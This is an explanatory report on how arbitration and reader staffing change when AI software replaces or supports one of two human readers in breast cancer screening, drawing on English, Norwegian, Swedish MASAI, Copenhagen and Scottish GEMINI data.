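# Arbitration and staffing when AI replaces one of two readers in breast cancer screening

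## Double reading and arbitration before AI

Breast cancer screening gives women without symptoms routine X-rays, called mammograms, to find tumours while they are small. In most European programmes, two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, one or more colleagues look again and decide whether the woman should come back for tests, a step called arbitration. Several services now give part of the reading to artificial intelligence (AI), which changes how many cases reach arbitration and what the arbitrators have to decide. The record of all-human reading is the baseline for judging these changes.

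### One mammogram's path

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years. When a 55-year-old woman attends, a radiographer takes four images, two of each breast. A reader, meaning a radiologist or other person qualified to assess screening mammograms, judges the images normal or suspicious, and a second reader does the same. A judgment of suspicious at this stage is called a flag.

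*Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) describes what happens after the two readings. If neither reader flags the mammogram, the service next contacts the woman three years later to invite her for screening. If both flag it, the service recalls her. If only one does, the case goes to arbitration, a human decision on whether to recall her. Recall means a clinical examination, further imaging and sometimes a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for laboratory testing. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In England in 2023–24, the service recalled 68,664 women and found cancer in 16,677, about one in four, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*.

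This example illustrates the measures for 1,000 women, using numbers rounded from the records of 45,602 women at two London centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). The service recalls 42 of the 1,000 women and finds cancer in 8, which are called screen-detected cancers. The recall rate is therefore 4.2%, the cancer detection rate is 8 per 1,000, and the positive predictive value of recall (the share of recalled women who have cancer) is 8 in 42, or 19%. Before the next scheduled screen, 3 of the women who were not recalled develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer. These are interval cancers. The next screen finds 5 more, called next-round cancers. Some but not all of these 8 later cancers were already visible on the first mammogram.

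Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the service recalls, and it depends heavily on who counts as having cancer. If the denominator includes only screen-detected and interval cancers, sensitivity is 8 in 11, or 73%. A stricter count that also includes next-round cancers lowers it to 8 in 16, or 50%, even though the readings are the same. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the service does not recall, hardly changes and is 950 of 984, or 96.5%, on the stricter count. Warren and colleagues use the stricter count, so the 48% sensitivity they report for two human readers does not indicate an unusually poor service.

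### What the second reader adds

The largest English evidence comes from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which analysed one year's routine data on 805,206 women at 33 centres. The centres found 7,055 cancers, of which 627 (8.9%) were flagged only by the second reader, or roughly one extra cancer per 1,280 second readings. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found a similar yield in a Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms. The second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616, raising the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000.

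Both figures probably overstate the second reader's contribution a little. A first reader who knows that a colleague will follow may read differently from one working alone. In England, arbitration may also have dismissed some cancers that a lone first reader would have recalled, and the 627 does not account for those. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled studies that compared single and double reading and found about half the gain, 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms. It also found 48 fewer interval cancers per 100,000, which is arguably better evidence for double reading because it suggests that the extra detections include tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. However, most of those studies date from the era of film. In a digital Spanish programme of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single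 Reading of Mammograms* found that double reading detected 148 cancers and single reading 137, with 16 and 27 interval cancers respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In the English data, the cancers found by the second reader were smaller (a mean of 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for invasive tumours) and more often ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Finding these early may save lives, but it may also lead to some women being treated for a disease that would never have troubled them. Detection rates alone cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

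The European evidence is mixed on whether double reading increases or reduces false alarms. One set of studies in the guideline implies 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women with double reading and another implies about 4 more, but both estimates are compatible with no difference. The guideline group recommended double reading only conditionally. Of its 20 voting members, 10 called the benefits small and 9 called them moderate.

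England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). Reading each woman's mammograms a second time means another 2.15 million readings. The European group put the average reading at 33 to 48 seconds, so the second readings would take between 20,000 and 29,000 hours a year. At the £5.90 per reading that Vargas-Palacios and colleagues use, they cost about £12.7 million. That is a small share of a national programme's budget, and the European group said the same of reading costs in general. But the hours have to come from a small pool of specialists.

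### Whether the second reader can see the first opinion

Double reading is blinded if the second reader cannot see the first reader's opinion. English screening software hides the opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place. Practice varies. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied the records of 1.12 million English women and found that the second reader was blinded in only 34% of cases.

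Second readers were more likely to agree with a flag from the first reader when they could see it, but seeing an all-clear did not seem to make them less likely to raise a flag themselves. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader agreed with the first reader's flag in an estimated 74.7% of cases if it was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had seen nothing, the second raised a flag in 2.3% of cases, whether or not the first reader's decision was visible. In a service that arbitrates only disagreements, the extra agreements lead to recall without a third reader examining the case.

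Recall was accordingly slightly lower with blinding, 3.96% against 4.16%, and cancer detection was about the same. Some of the gap in recall must have another cause, because first readers, who never see an earlier opinion, also flagged fewer women where the second reader was blind. Still, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference within the six centres that used both methods.

In the Netherlands, blinding had the opposite effect on recall. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, alternated the two methods month by month over 87,487 mammograms, a stronger design than comparing centres. Blinding raised the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.3% and sensitivity from 76% to 83%. The results probably differed because the two services handled disagreements differently, and blinding produces more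 disagreements. The Dutch service recalled every woman its readers disagreed about, while the English centres sent such cases to arbitrators, who cleared many of them.

### Two rules and three forms

Services use one of two rules to decide which cases go to arbitration. Under the disagreements-only rule, a case goes to arbitration when only one reader flags it, and recall is automatic when both do. Under the every-flag rule, every case flagged by at least one reader goes to arbitration.

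A service's arbitration rate (the share of screened women whose mammograms go to arbitration) is hard to interpret without knowing its rule for which cases to arbitrate. At two London centres studied by Warren and colleagues, the rate with two human readers was 3.9% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 11.3% at the centre that arbitrated every flag. The second centre arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, but its readers also flagged more often. At least one reader flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer there, compared with 6.4% at the other centre. This makes sense if a flag commits the service only to a discussion. After arbitration the difference was gone, with specificity at 96.6% and 96.4%.

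Norway applies the every-flag rule nationally. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women screened there. Each reader scored each breast from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher from either reader led to a discussion. By the paper's counts, the radiologists cleared 27,008 of 35,818 disagreements, about three quarters, and 3,234 of the 14,204 mammograms that both readers had flagged. Under the disagreements-only rule, those 3,234 women would all have gone for tests, unless the readers had set a higher bar for flagging.

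In arbitration, a third reader may decide alone, two readers may discuss the case, or a panel may meet. The UK's official *Arbitration guidance* allowed for a single arbitrator, a small group or a panel, but the government has since withdrawn it (*Breast screening*, 2016). Of 46 English centres in the trial whose data Cooper and colleagues used, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. Norwegian readers settle cases in pairs and call in a third radiologist if they cannot agree.

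Swedish services use the term "consensus discussion". In Skåne, where Lång, Josefsson and colleagues ran the trial behind *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the second reader sees the first opinion, and either reader may refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Because referral is optional, the Swedish practice fits neither rule exactly. The trial's control group, which had ordinary double reading, needed 83,231 readings, including those at consensus meetings, for 40,024 women. Its recall rate was 2.0%, about half the English rate.

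Panels are popular partly because people assume that a group will miss fewer cancers. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017), which covered 26 studies, found no support for this assumption. It did find accounts of meetings in which one dominant reader swayed the others, and of people shifting their judgement towards what they thought the others wanted to hear. The European Commission's group likewise saw no difference in accuracy between the forms of arbitration. Few studies set out to compare them, so this is weak evidence that they are equally accurate, but there is no good reason yet to prefer one on accuracy.

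### What human arbitrators achieved

Arbitration reliably cuts recalls. In the English data from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, at least one reader flagged 6.19% of women, but the centres recalled 4.08%, which is fewer than the 4.76% whom the first readers flagged. About 17,000 flagged women avoided further tests, and the programme still detected the 627 cancers that only the second readers had flagged.

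Three local audits examined arbitration more closely. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reviewed two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, where a third reader arbitrates. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, covered two years of consensus meetings at one unit in Northern Ireland. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (2023), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, audited 18 months of weekly group meetings in Bath, which discussed every flagged case. The Bath unit is a symptomatic clinic, where cancer is more likely than in screening, so its figures do not apply to screening.

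| Source | Who decided | Rule | Cases | Cleared | Recalled | Cancers among recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martiniussen and colleagues, Norway | Two radiologists, a third if split | Every flag | 50,022 | 30,242 (60%) | 19,780 | 3,024 (15%) |
| Garnett, Coventry | Third reader | Disagreements | 5,635 | 4,116 (73%) | 1,519 | 128 (8%) |
| Robinson and Johnston, Northern Ireland | Consensus meeting | Disagreements | 815 | 503 (62%) | 312 | 40 (13%) |
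| Frost and colleagues, Bath (symptomatic) | Weekly group | Every flag | 395 | 183 (46%) | 212 | 51 (24%) |

A Dublin panel of three to five radiologists cleared a similar share of disagreements (60%), and the women it recalled accounted for 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. The equivalent share of cancers in Coventry was 3.6%.

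The three UK audits count the cancers among women who were recalled. It is harder to learn what happened to the women whom arbitrators decided not to recall, because that takes years of follow-up. Hackney and colleagues thought the follow-up in the studies they reviewed was too poor to determine whether arbitration works.

In Norwegian follow-up data, 117 of 911 interval cancers (12.8%) and 277 of 2,016 cancers found at the next screening round (13.7%) were in women whose mammograms a reader had flagged but the consensus discussion had dismissed. About 4 in every 1,000 of these women developed an interval cancer, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 women whom neither reader had flagged. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a first screen, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high in the women dismissed at consensus.

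The 394 is an upper limit on the number of cancers that arbitrators saw and dismissed, because Martiniussen and colleagues matched flags to women and not to places in the breast. Some of the later tumours must have grown elsewhere in the same breast or in the other one. Still, the doubled odds mean that a dismissed flag carries information, which the service ignores when it treats the woman like anyone else with a normal result. The Norwegian group suggests personalised follow-up instead. By contrast, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of an older and much more sparing service, found that double reading with consensus detected 37 additional cancers and that only one interval cancer had been dismissed in discussion.

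Warren and colleagues tested human arbitration differently, by having 22 readers work in pairs to re-arbitrate the cases that the original readers at the two London centres had flagged. The pairs spared roughly 2,300 women without cancer from recall. They also cleared 56 women who had cancer or would be diagnosed with it by the end of the next round: 13 with interval cancers, 17 with next-round cancers and 26 whose cancers the real service had found at the time. The pairs could only match or fall short of the original process on screen-detected cancers, because a cancer is only "screen-detected" if the original process recalled the woman. They also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient's care. Even so, experienced readers looking at the same flagged mammograms reached the opposite decision on about 1 in 14 of the screen-detected cancers, which suggests that any single arbitration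 involves a good deal of chance.

### Too few readers

The case for replacing one of the two human readers rests more on the difficulty of staffing double reading than on any fault in it. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. Those figures cover all clinical radiologists. For breast radiologists, Hackney and colleagues cited a Royal College of Radiologists prediction, now about a decade old, that 21% would retire within five years. Almost all NHS radiology departments pay temporary staff to do some of their work, and Vargas-Palacios and colleagues priced a reading by such staff at £10.30, compared with £5.90 in-house. Demand is also rising, with England screening 10.3% more women in 2024/25 than in the year before.

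Reports from Ireland and Sweden describe the same strain without putting a number on the shortage. The *BreastCheck Interval Cancer Report 2020* (2020), written by an expert group for Ireland's national health service, the HSE, lists the "sustainable recruitment of radiologists" among the matters needing attention in the immediate future. Lång and colleagues, writing from Sweden, describe a shortage of breast radiologists in many countries that makes double reading hard to sustain.

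## Where AI enters the reading process

A service that is short of readers can use AI in several ways to reduce the number of human readings, and its choice determines what happens when the AI and a person disagree. The software works similarly in each case. It searches the images for areas that resemble the cancers in its training data and gives the mammogram a score for how suspicious it looks. The service chooses an operating point, the score above which the AI flags a mammogram. Lowering it finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

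In the best-known trial, Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI score decided whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram, and the radiologists could also see marks that the software had placed on suspicious areas. The AI had no vote that could send a case to arbitration. The common description of MASAI as replacing one of two readers with AI is therefore misleading. A systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, lists MASAI as triage plus detection support, and a different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, as AI replacing one of two readers.

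### Four designs

In substitution, AI replaces one of the two readers for every mammogram it can process. In triage, an AI score determines whether one or two people read the mammogram, and the readers may also see AI marks. When AI is a supporting reader, a second person reads the mammogram only if the AI and the first reader disagree. When AI is an extra reader, two people read every mammogram as before, and the service then reviews the cases of women whom the AI flagged but the readers did not recall.

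| Design | Who reads | If AI and people agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | One person and AI | Neither flags: normal result. Both flag: recall, or arbitration under the every-flag rule | Arbitration |
| Triage in MASAI | One person for most scores, two for the highest | The readers' decision stands | The readers' decision stands, but they may refer the case to a consensus discussion |
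| Triage in Copenhagen | One person for low scores, two for the rest | Low score and no flag: normal result | Low score but the radiologist flags: consensus discussion |
| Supporting reader | One person and AI, then a second person if needed | As in substitution | The service drops the AI result and a second person reads. Arbitration follows if the two people disagree |
| Extra reader | Two people, then AI | The decision stands | AI flags a woman not recalled: further human review. AI does not flag a recalled woman: the recall stands |

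Most women screened do not have cancer, so most AI flags are false alarms, and the designs differ in the work each one creates. In substitution, a false AI flag leads to arbitration unless the human reader has made the same mistake. When AI is a supporting reader, a false flag leads to one ordinary second reading, which double reading would have needed anyway. The same is true of a needlessly high score in MASAI. When AI is an extra reader, a false flag leads to a review that the service would not otherwise have held.

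The designs also differ in how they handle a cancer that only the AI has flagged. Under substitution, the case goes to arbitration, where someone must be persuaded to recall the woman. When the AI is a supporting reader, its flag brings in a second person, but if that person also sees nothing, the two human readers agree and the case never reaches an arbitrator. A supporting reader can save a great deal of reading, but it does little for cancers that both people would miss, which are the ones the extra-reader design is meant to find.

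### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Only 172 women opted out. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for all the women assigned.

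The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth meant to fall at each level. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. According to Lång and colleagues, MASAI concentrated on the top tenth because earlier studies of the same software version had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers there. Those studies found only 45% of interval cancers there, so more than half of the cancers that double reading had missed had scores that MASAI would assign to a single reader. When the software failed to process a mammogram, which happened 342 times, the unit used its usual double reading.

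The radiologists knew the score from the start, because both the worklist and the monitor displayed it. They had instructions to look at the images without the marks first and to switch the marks on at the end. Only mammograms scoring 8 to 10 had marks, because Lång and colleagues wanted to avoid distracting readers and raising false alarms. Second readings were unblinded, as usual in Skåne. Under the protocol, readers were also to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

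Radiologists therefore had a good deal more information when reading for the AI group than for the control group, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. The radiologists also could not be blinded to which group they were reading. They rolled a die before each session to determine the group, which stopped them from choosing it, but they could still have read more carefully in one group than in the other.

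AI-supported screening found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) for double reading. The detection rate was 1.29 times as high with AI, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.09 to 1.51. The AI group had about as many false alarms as the double-reading group (772 and 765), even with 44% fewer readings.

Lång and colleagues' earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000. The increase in the ratio from about 1.2 to 1.29 may mean that readers got better at using the system. It may also be chance, so the 29% figure is best treated as approximate.

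Extra detections are less welcome if they are mostly harmless tumours. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ. About half of that increase was high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. This mix is fairly reassuring, but it does not show how many of the 76 women would have come to harm without the earlier diagnosis.

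### MASAI's interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which depends much less on how many harmless tumours screening finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

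MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, which Lång and colleagues say they chose by considering interval cancers and reading workload together. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly.

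MASAI's data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Its design is therefore unlikely to raise interval cancers by a fifth or more, but the result does not show that it lowers them. At the control group's rate, an 18% increase would mean about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Accepting that risk in exchange for 44% fewer readings is a judgement about values and staffing. A service that would tolerate only a 10% increase could not take MASAI as proof of safety.

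Lund University, where the trial team works, announced that AI-supported screening had led to "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". The count is correct (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 cancers in a trial this large could easily be chance (p=0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, though a larger study might confirm the differences.

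Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both. These figures use the looser count, which excludes next-round cancers. Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

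Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but 420 have been found so far in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the difference of 65 probably comes from tumours in the control group that the next screen will find. Some may come from tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and some may be chance. If the next screen finds a lower rate of cancers in the AI group than in the control group, that would be good evidence that AI had led to earlier diagnoses.

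A trial in *Nature Medicine*, which cancer.fr (2026) summarises, went further than MASAI by having no person read the low-risk mammograms. Detection rose by 15.2%, but recall also rose by 14.8%, and the recall rate did not meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. MASAI kept a radiologist on every mammogram, so its results provide little evidence about leaving the low-risk ones to AI alone.

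All of MASAI's evidence comes from one reading unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and mostly very experienced radiologists. Several Swedish regions have already introduced AI-supported mammography (Nordic Life Science, *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*), without waiting for a second trial.

### Live triage in the Capital Region of Denmark

The screening programme for Copenhagen and its surroundings began using AI in routine care on 18 November 2021, after testing the software on old mammograms from 114,421 women. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region of Denmark*, Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, describes a simulation in which AI read every mammogram alone, at a sensitivity matched to the radiologists'. It produced 5,825 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 2,107. In another simulation,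 AI was the sole reader for only the lowest-risk mammograms and sent women with the very highest-risk mammograms straight to recall, and false alarms fell by a quarter. The live service is more cautious than either simulation, as a radiologist reads every mammogram and AI cannot recall anyone.

At first, one radiologist read mammograms with a score of up to 5, and two read the rest. On 3 May 2022 the programme raised the cut-off to 7. AI has by definition passed the low-scoring mammograms, so it and the radiologist can disagree only when the radiologist flags one. This makes the arrangement less like substitution than it sounds when Vejborg counts AI as the first reader and the radiologist as the second. Flagged cases go to a consensus discussion, which serves as a check on a lone radiologist's wish to recall. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers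 around Danish capital* explains that radiologists always make the final decision there. For higher scores, two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing each other's opinions, with AI marks to help them.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in the year or so before the change with women screened in the 11 months after it. The table shows its results alongside MASAI's.

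| Measure | MASAI, double reading | MASAI, with AI | Copenhagen, before AI | Copenhagen, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Recall rate | 1.94% | 2.09% | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False alarms | 1.45% | 1.46% | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 25.5% | 30.5% | 22.6% | 33.6% |

On these numbers, Copenhagen did better than MASAI, finding more cancers while recalling fewer women, with a third fewer readings. The share of invasive cancers that were 1 cm or smaller also rose, from 36.6% to 44.9%. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes during the same period, and quite a lot else changed in Copenhagen.

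The biggest change was in the time between screens. The pandemic and a shortage of radiologists had delayed invitations, and the median time since a woman's last mammogram rose from 845 days before AI to 993 days with it. Tumours had about five more months to appear and grow, so detection would probably have risen even without AI. Lauritzen and colleagues reply, in comments quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2024), that detection held steady or improved whatever the gap, so the delay cannot be the whole explanation.

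Vejborg's breakdown only partly supports this reply. Among women screened 2.33 to 2.66 years after their last mammogram, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, which is unlikely to be chance. But most women in the AI period had waited longer. Their rate was 7.7 per 1,000, compared with 6.6 before AI among women who had waited as long. There were so few such women in the earlier period that their true rate could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 12.5.

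The fall in recall from 3.09% to 2.46% with AI looks partly like a return to normal, because the rate in the comparison period was unusually high. In the previous screening round, from July 2018 to September 2020, the region had recalled 2.5% of women. Part of the fall also followed the change of cut-off. Vejborg reports a recall rate of 2.72% before the programme raised the cut-off and 2.29% after, though that too is a before-and-after comparison.

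As in MASAI, the effects of triage cannot be separated from those of the AI marks. The radiologists also knew which mammograms the software had classed as probably normal, which could make a single reader less watchful or less inclined to flag something doubtful. Lauritzen's team told RSNA News, in *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, that the results depend on the reading protocol and on how radiologists interact with the AI. A service with different readers and rules should not expect the same results.

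By the end of 2022, the low-scoring group, which kept one human reader, contained 53,438 of 79,270 mammograms. Radiologists recalled 215 women from this group and found 14 cancers, about one for every 3,800 readings. English second readers, who read all mammograms, found one additional cancer for every 1,280 readings. According to Vejborg, all 14 cancers in the low-scoring group were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The radiologists could see the earlier images, but the software could not. Software that used earlier images might catch some of these cancers, but for now, removing the human reader from this group would mean missing them.

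Lauritzen and colleagues followed women for as little as 180 days, which is too short to count the cancers that the single reader missed. Their later, larger study counts interval cancers and compares 114,823 women screened before AI was introduced with 156,151 screened using AI for triage and decision support. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% before AI to 73.3% with it, and the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%.

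The higher sensitivity and the lower interval cancer ratio are the same result, with the same p-value of 0.049. The ratio is the share of known cancers that screening missed, which is 100% minus the sensitivity. It can fall because screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000, and combining these rates with the ratios gives about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods. Interval cancers therefore did not increase when one radiologist took over much of the work of two, which is good evidence that triage is safe. However, finding more cancers at screening did not visibly reduce the number of interval cancers.

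Reviews that pool many studies suggest smaller gains in detection than MASAI's. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found practically no difference in detection between AI-supported and double reading, with a detection rate ratio of 1.01 overall and 1.02 for triage. One possible reason is that the review includes retrospective studies. When a study adds AI to readings made years earlier, the AI's marks cannot help those readers notice a tumour.

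*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that more cancers were detected with AI in non-randomised studies, with a ratio of 1.22. Its estimate from three randomised or paired trials is 1.13, but the interval runs from 0.83 to 1.55. The interval is wide partly because each trial used AI in a different way, and their average does not describe any design that a service could adopt.

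### AI as a supporting reader

The evidence for the supporting reader comes from simulation. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) applied the design to the records of 280,594 mammograms from seven sites in two countries. The AI agreed with the first reader on 245,395 (87%) of them, so these would not have needed a second human reader.

Substitution would send the other 35,199 cases directly to arbitration. In the simulation, an ordinary second reader read them first, which left 5,056, or 2% of all mammograms, for the arbitrators. Every measure of screening performance was either better than with double reading or not worse by more than the study's margin.

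The second readers in these records were reading every case, and most cases were normal. In a live service, second readers would see only disputed cases. Even if the screen hid the earlier opinions, they would know that either the first reader or the AI had flagged each case they received. Blinding would be partly lost, and Cooper and colleagues' English data suggest that readers are more inclined to flag a mammogram when they know that a colleague has done so. The simulation study concludes that research is needed on how second readers would behave.

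A narrower version lets AI replace the second reader only when neither the AI nor the first reader flags the mammogram. If both flag it, a second person still reads it. This saves only slightly less work, since both rarely flag the same mammogram, and it ensures that no woman is recalled without a second person reading her mammogram.

### GEMINI and the extra reader

The extra-reader design was in live use in Hungary before it came to Scotland. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) found that it could detect 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading alone. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report on the Scottish evaluation, GEMINI, which ran from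 February to October 2023 in the NHS's Grampian region, around Aberdeen.

GEMINI left the existing service as it was. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, without seeing any AI result. AI software called Mia processed the same images in the background. Its result was shown only if it flagged a woman whom the service had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the case together, with the suspicious areas outlined and earlier images available. They were instructed to recall women for subtle changes as well as for plainly suspicious ones.

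Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers among the 10,889 women in the evaluation. The AI flagged another 1,345 women (12.4% of the total) for review by senior readers, who recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. The live design therefore raised detection by 10.4% and recall by 11.3%, and the extra reviews added work.

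Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration after readers disagreed about the mammogram, so not everyone had overlooked them. In those cases, the AI flag led to a second arbitration by a larger, more senior group with a lower threshold for recall, and some of the benefit may come from that second arbitration. An evaluation could measure how much by also sending such a panel a random sample of dismissed cases with no AI flag.

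The senior readers rejected 1,290 of the AI flags, just over half of them because the area had not changed notably since earlier mammograms. In another 30%, the area had features of a harmless condition, and in 7% it was calcium deposits in blood vessels. Mia, like the software in Copenhagen, did not use earlier mammograms, and it might raise far fewer false alarms if it could.

The main results combine this live process with a simulation. De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows, and their main one adds the extra reader to the narrower supporting-reader design, in which AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both find nothing suspicious. (They call this design "triage negatives", although a person still reads every mammogram, and whether anyone else reads it depends on the AI's agreement with the first reader, not on the AI's score alone.) The combined workflow would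 find 10.4% more cancers with about the same recall rate and 19% to 31% fewer readings, depending on the size of the review panel.

The *GEMINI Evaluation Plan* (Kheiron Medical Technologies, NHS Grampian and the University of Aberdeen, 2023) states that the evaluation in Grampian would measure how much work AI could save readers but would not reduce their workload, so every woman still had two human readings. This made it possible to check what the second readers had contributed. If AI had replaced them as planned, about 60 women (12.2% of recalls) would not have been recalled, and none of them turned out to have cancer.

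The simulation lost no cancers, which is encouraging, but it included only 106, so the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3%. When de Vries and colleagues simulated the same design at a less sensitive operating point, it lost one cancer. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that often no colleague would read after them.

The full supporting-reader design, in which AI can also confirm a first reader's flag, is harder to simulate because it would recall some women whom the real service did not. Without further tests, nobody can know whether those women had cancer. In the evaluation plan, this was expected to affect about 0.3% of screens, and the resulting detection rates were treated as minimum estimates. At one operating point, the design would have reduced recall by 5.8% and missed one cancer overall. At the more sensitive one,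 it would have found one more cancer than double reading and raised recall by 1.4%.

GEMINI also had practical problems that a simulation on old images would not reveal. A coding error in an older computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software. About a tenth of the mammograms it did receive (1,260) fell outside its intended use. A service would still need two people to read such mammograms, so the gains across everyone screened would be smaller than those reported. The AI flagged 14.6% of mammograms, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site. Kheiron, the maker of Mia, had recommended recalibrating it before GEMINI began, but there was no time.

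De Vries and colleagues published before they had the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers. GEMINI therefore cannot show whether finding the 11 extra cancers prevented later ones, or how many cancers both the readers and the AI missed. The study covered one region and one AI product. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that GEMINI's findings support a larger trial, EDITH, which will evaluate AI in breast screening at sites across the UK.

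## How AI changes the number of cases sent to arbitration

When AI replaces one of two readers, it disagrees with the remaining reader more often than a second person would, so more cases go to arbitration. The arbitration rate rose by about a fifth in some studies and nearly quadrupled in one. The size of the increase depends on how often the AI flags cases, how often the human reader flags the same ones, and which flagged cases the service chooses to arbitrate.

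### Flag rates and overlap

Suppose two people read the mammograms of 1,000 women. Each flags 50 women, including 30 whom both flag. Each reader therefore flags 20 women whom the other does not. Under the disagreements-only rule, these 40 cases go to arbitration, a rate of 4%. Under the every-flag rule, the 30 shared flags go as well, and the rate is 7%.

Suppose that AI replaces the second reader and also flags 50 women, but only 15 of them are flagged by the human reader too. Each flags 35 women alone, so 70 cases go to arbitration under the disagreements-only rule. The arbitration rate rises from 4% to 7%, even though the AI flags no more women than the person it replaced. If the service then lowers the operating point so that the AI flags 75 women, 17 of whom the human reader also flags, the rate reaches 9.1%.

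| Readers of 1,000 mammograms | First reader flags | Second reader or AI flags | Both flag | Arbitrated, disagreements only | Arbitrated, every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Person and AI, equal flag rates | 50 | 50 | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Person and AI, lower operating point | 50 | 75 | 17 | 91 | 108 |

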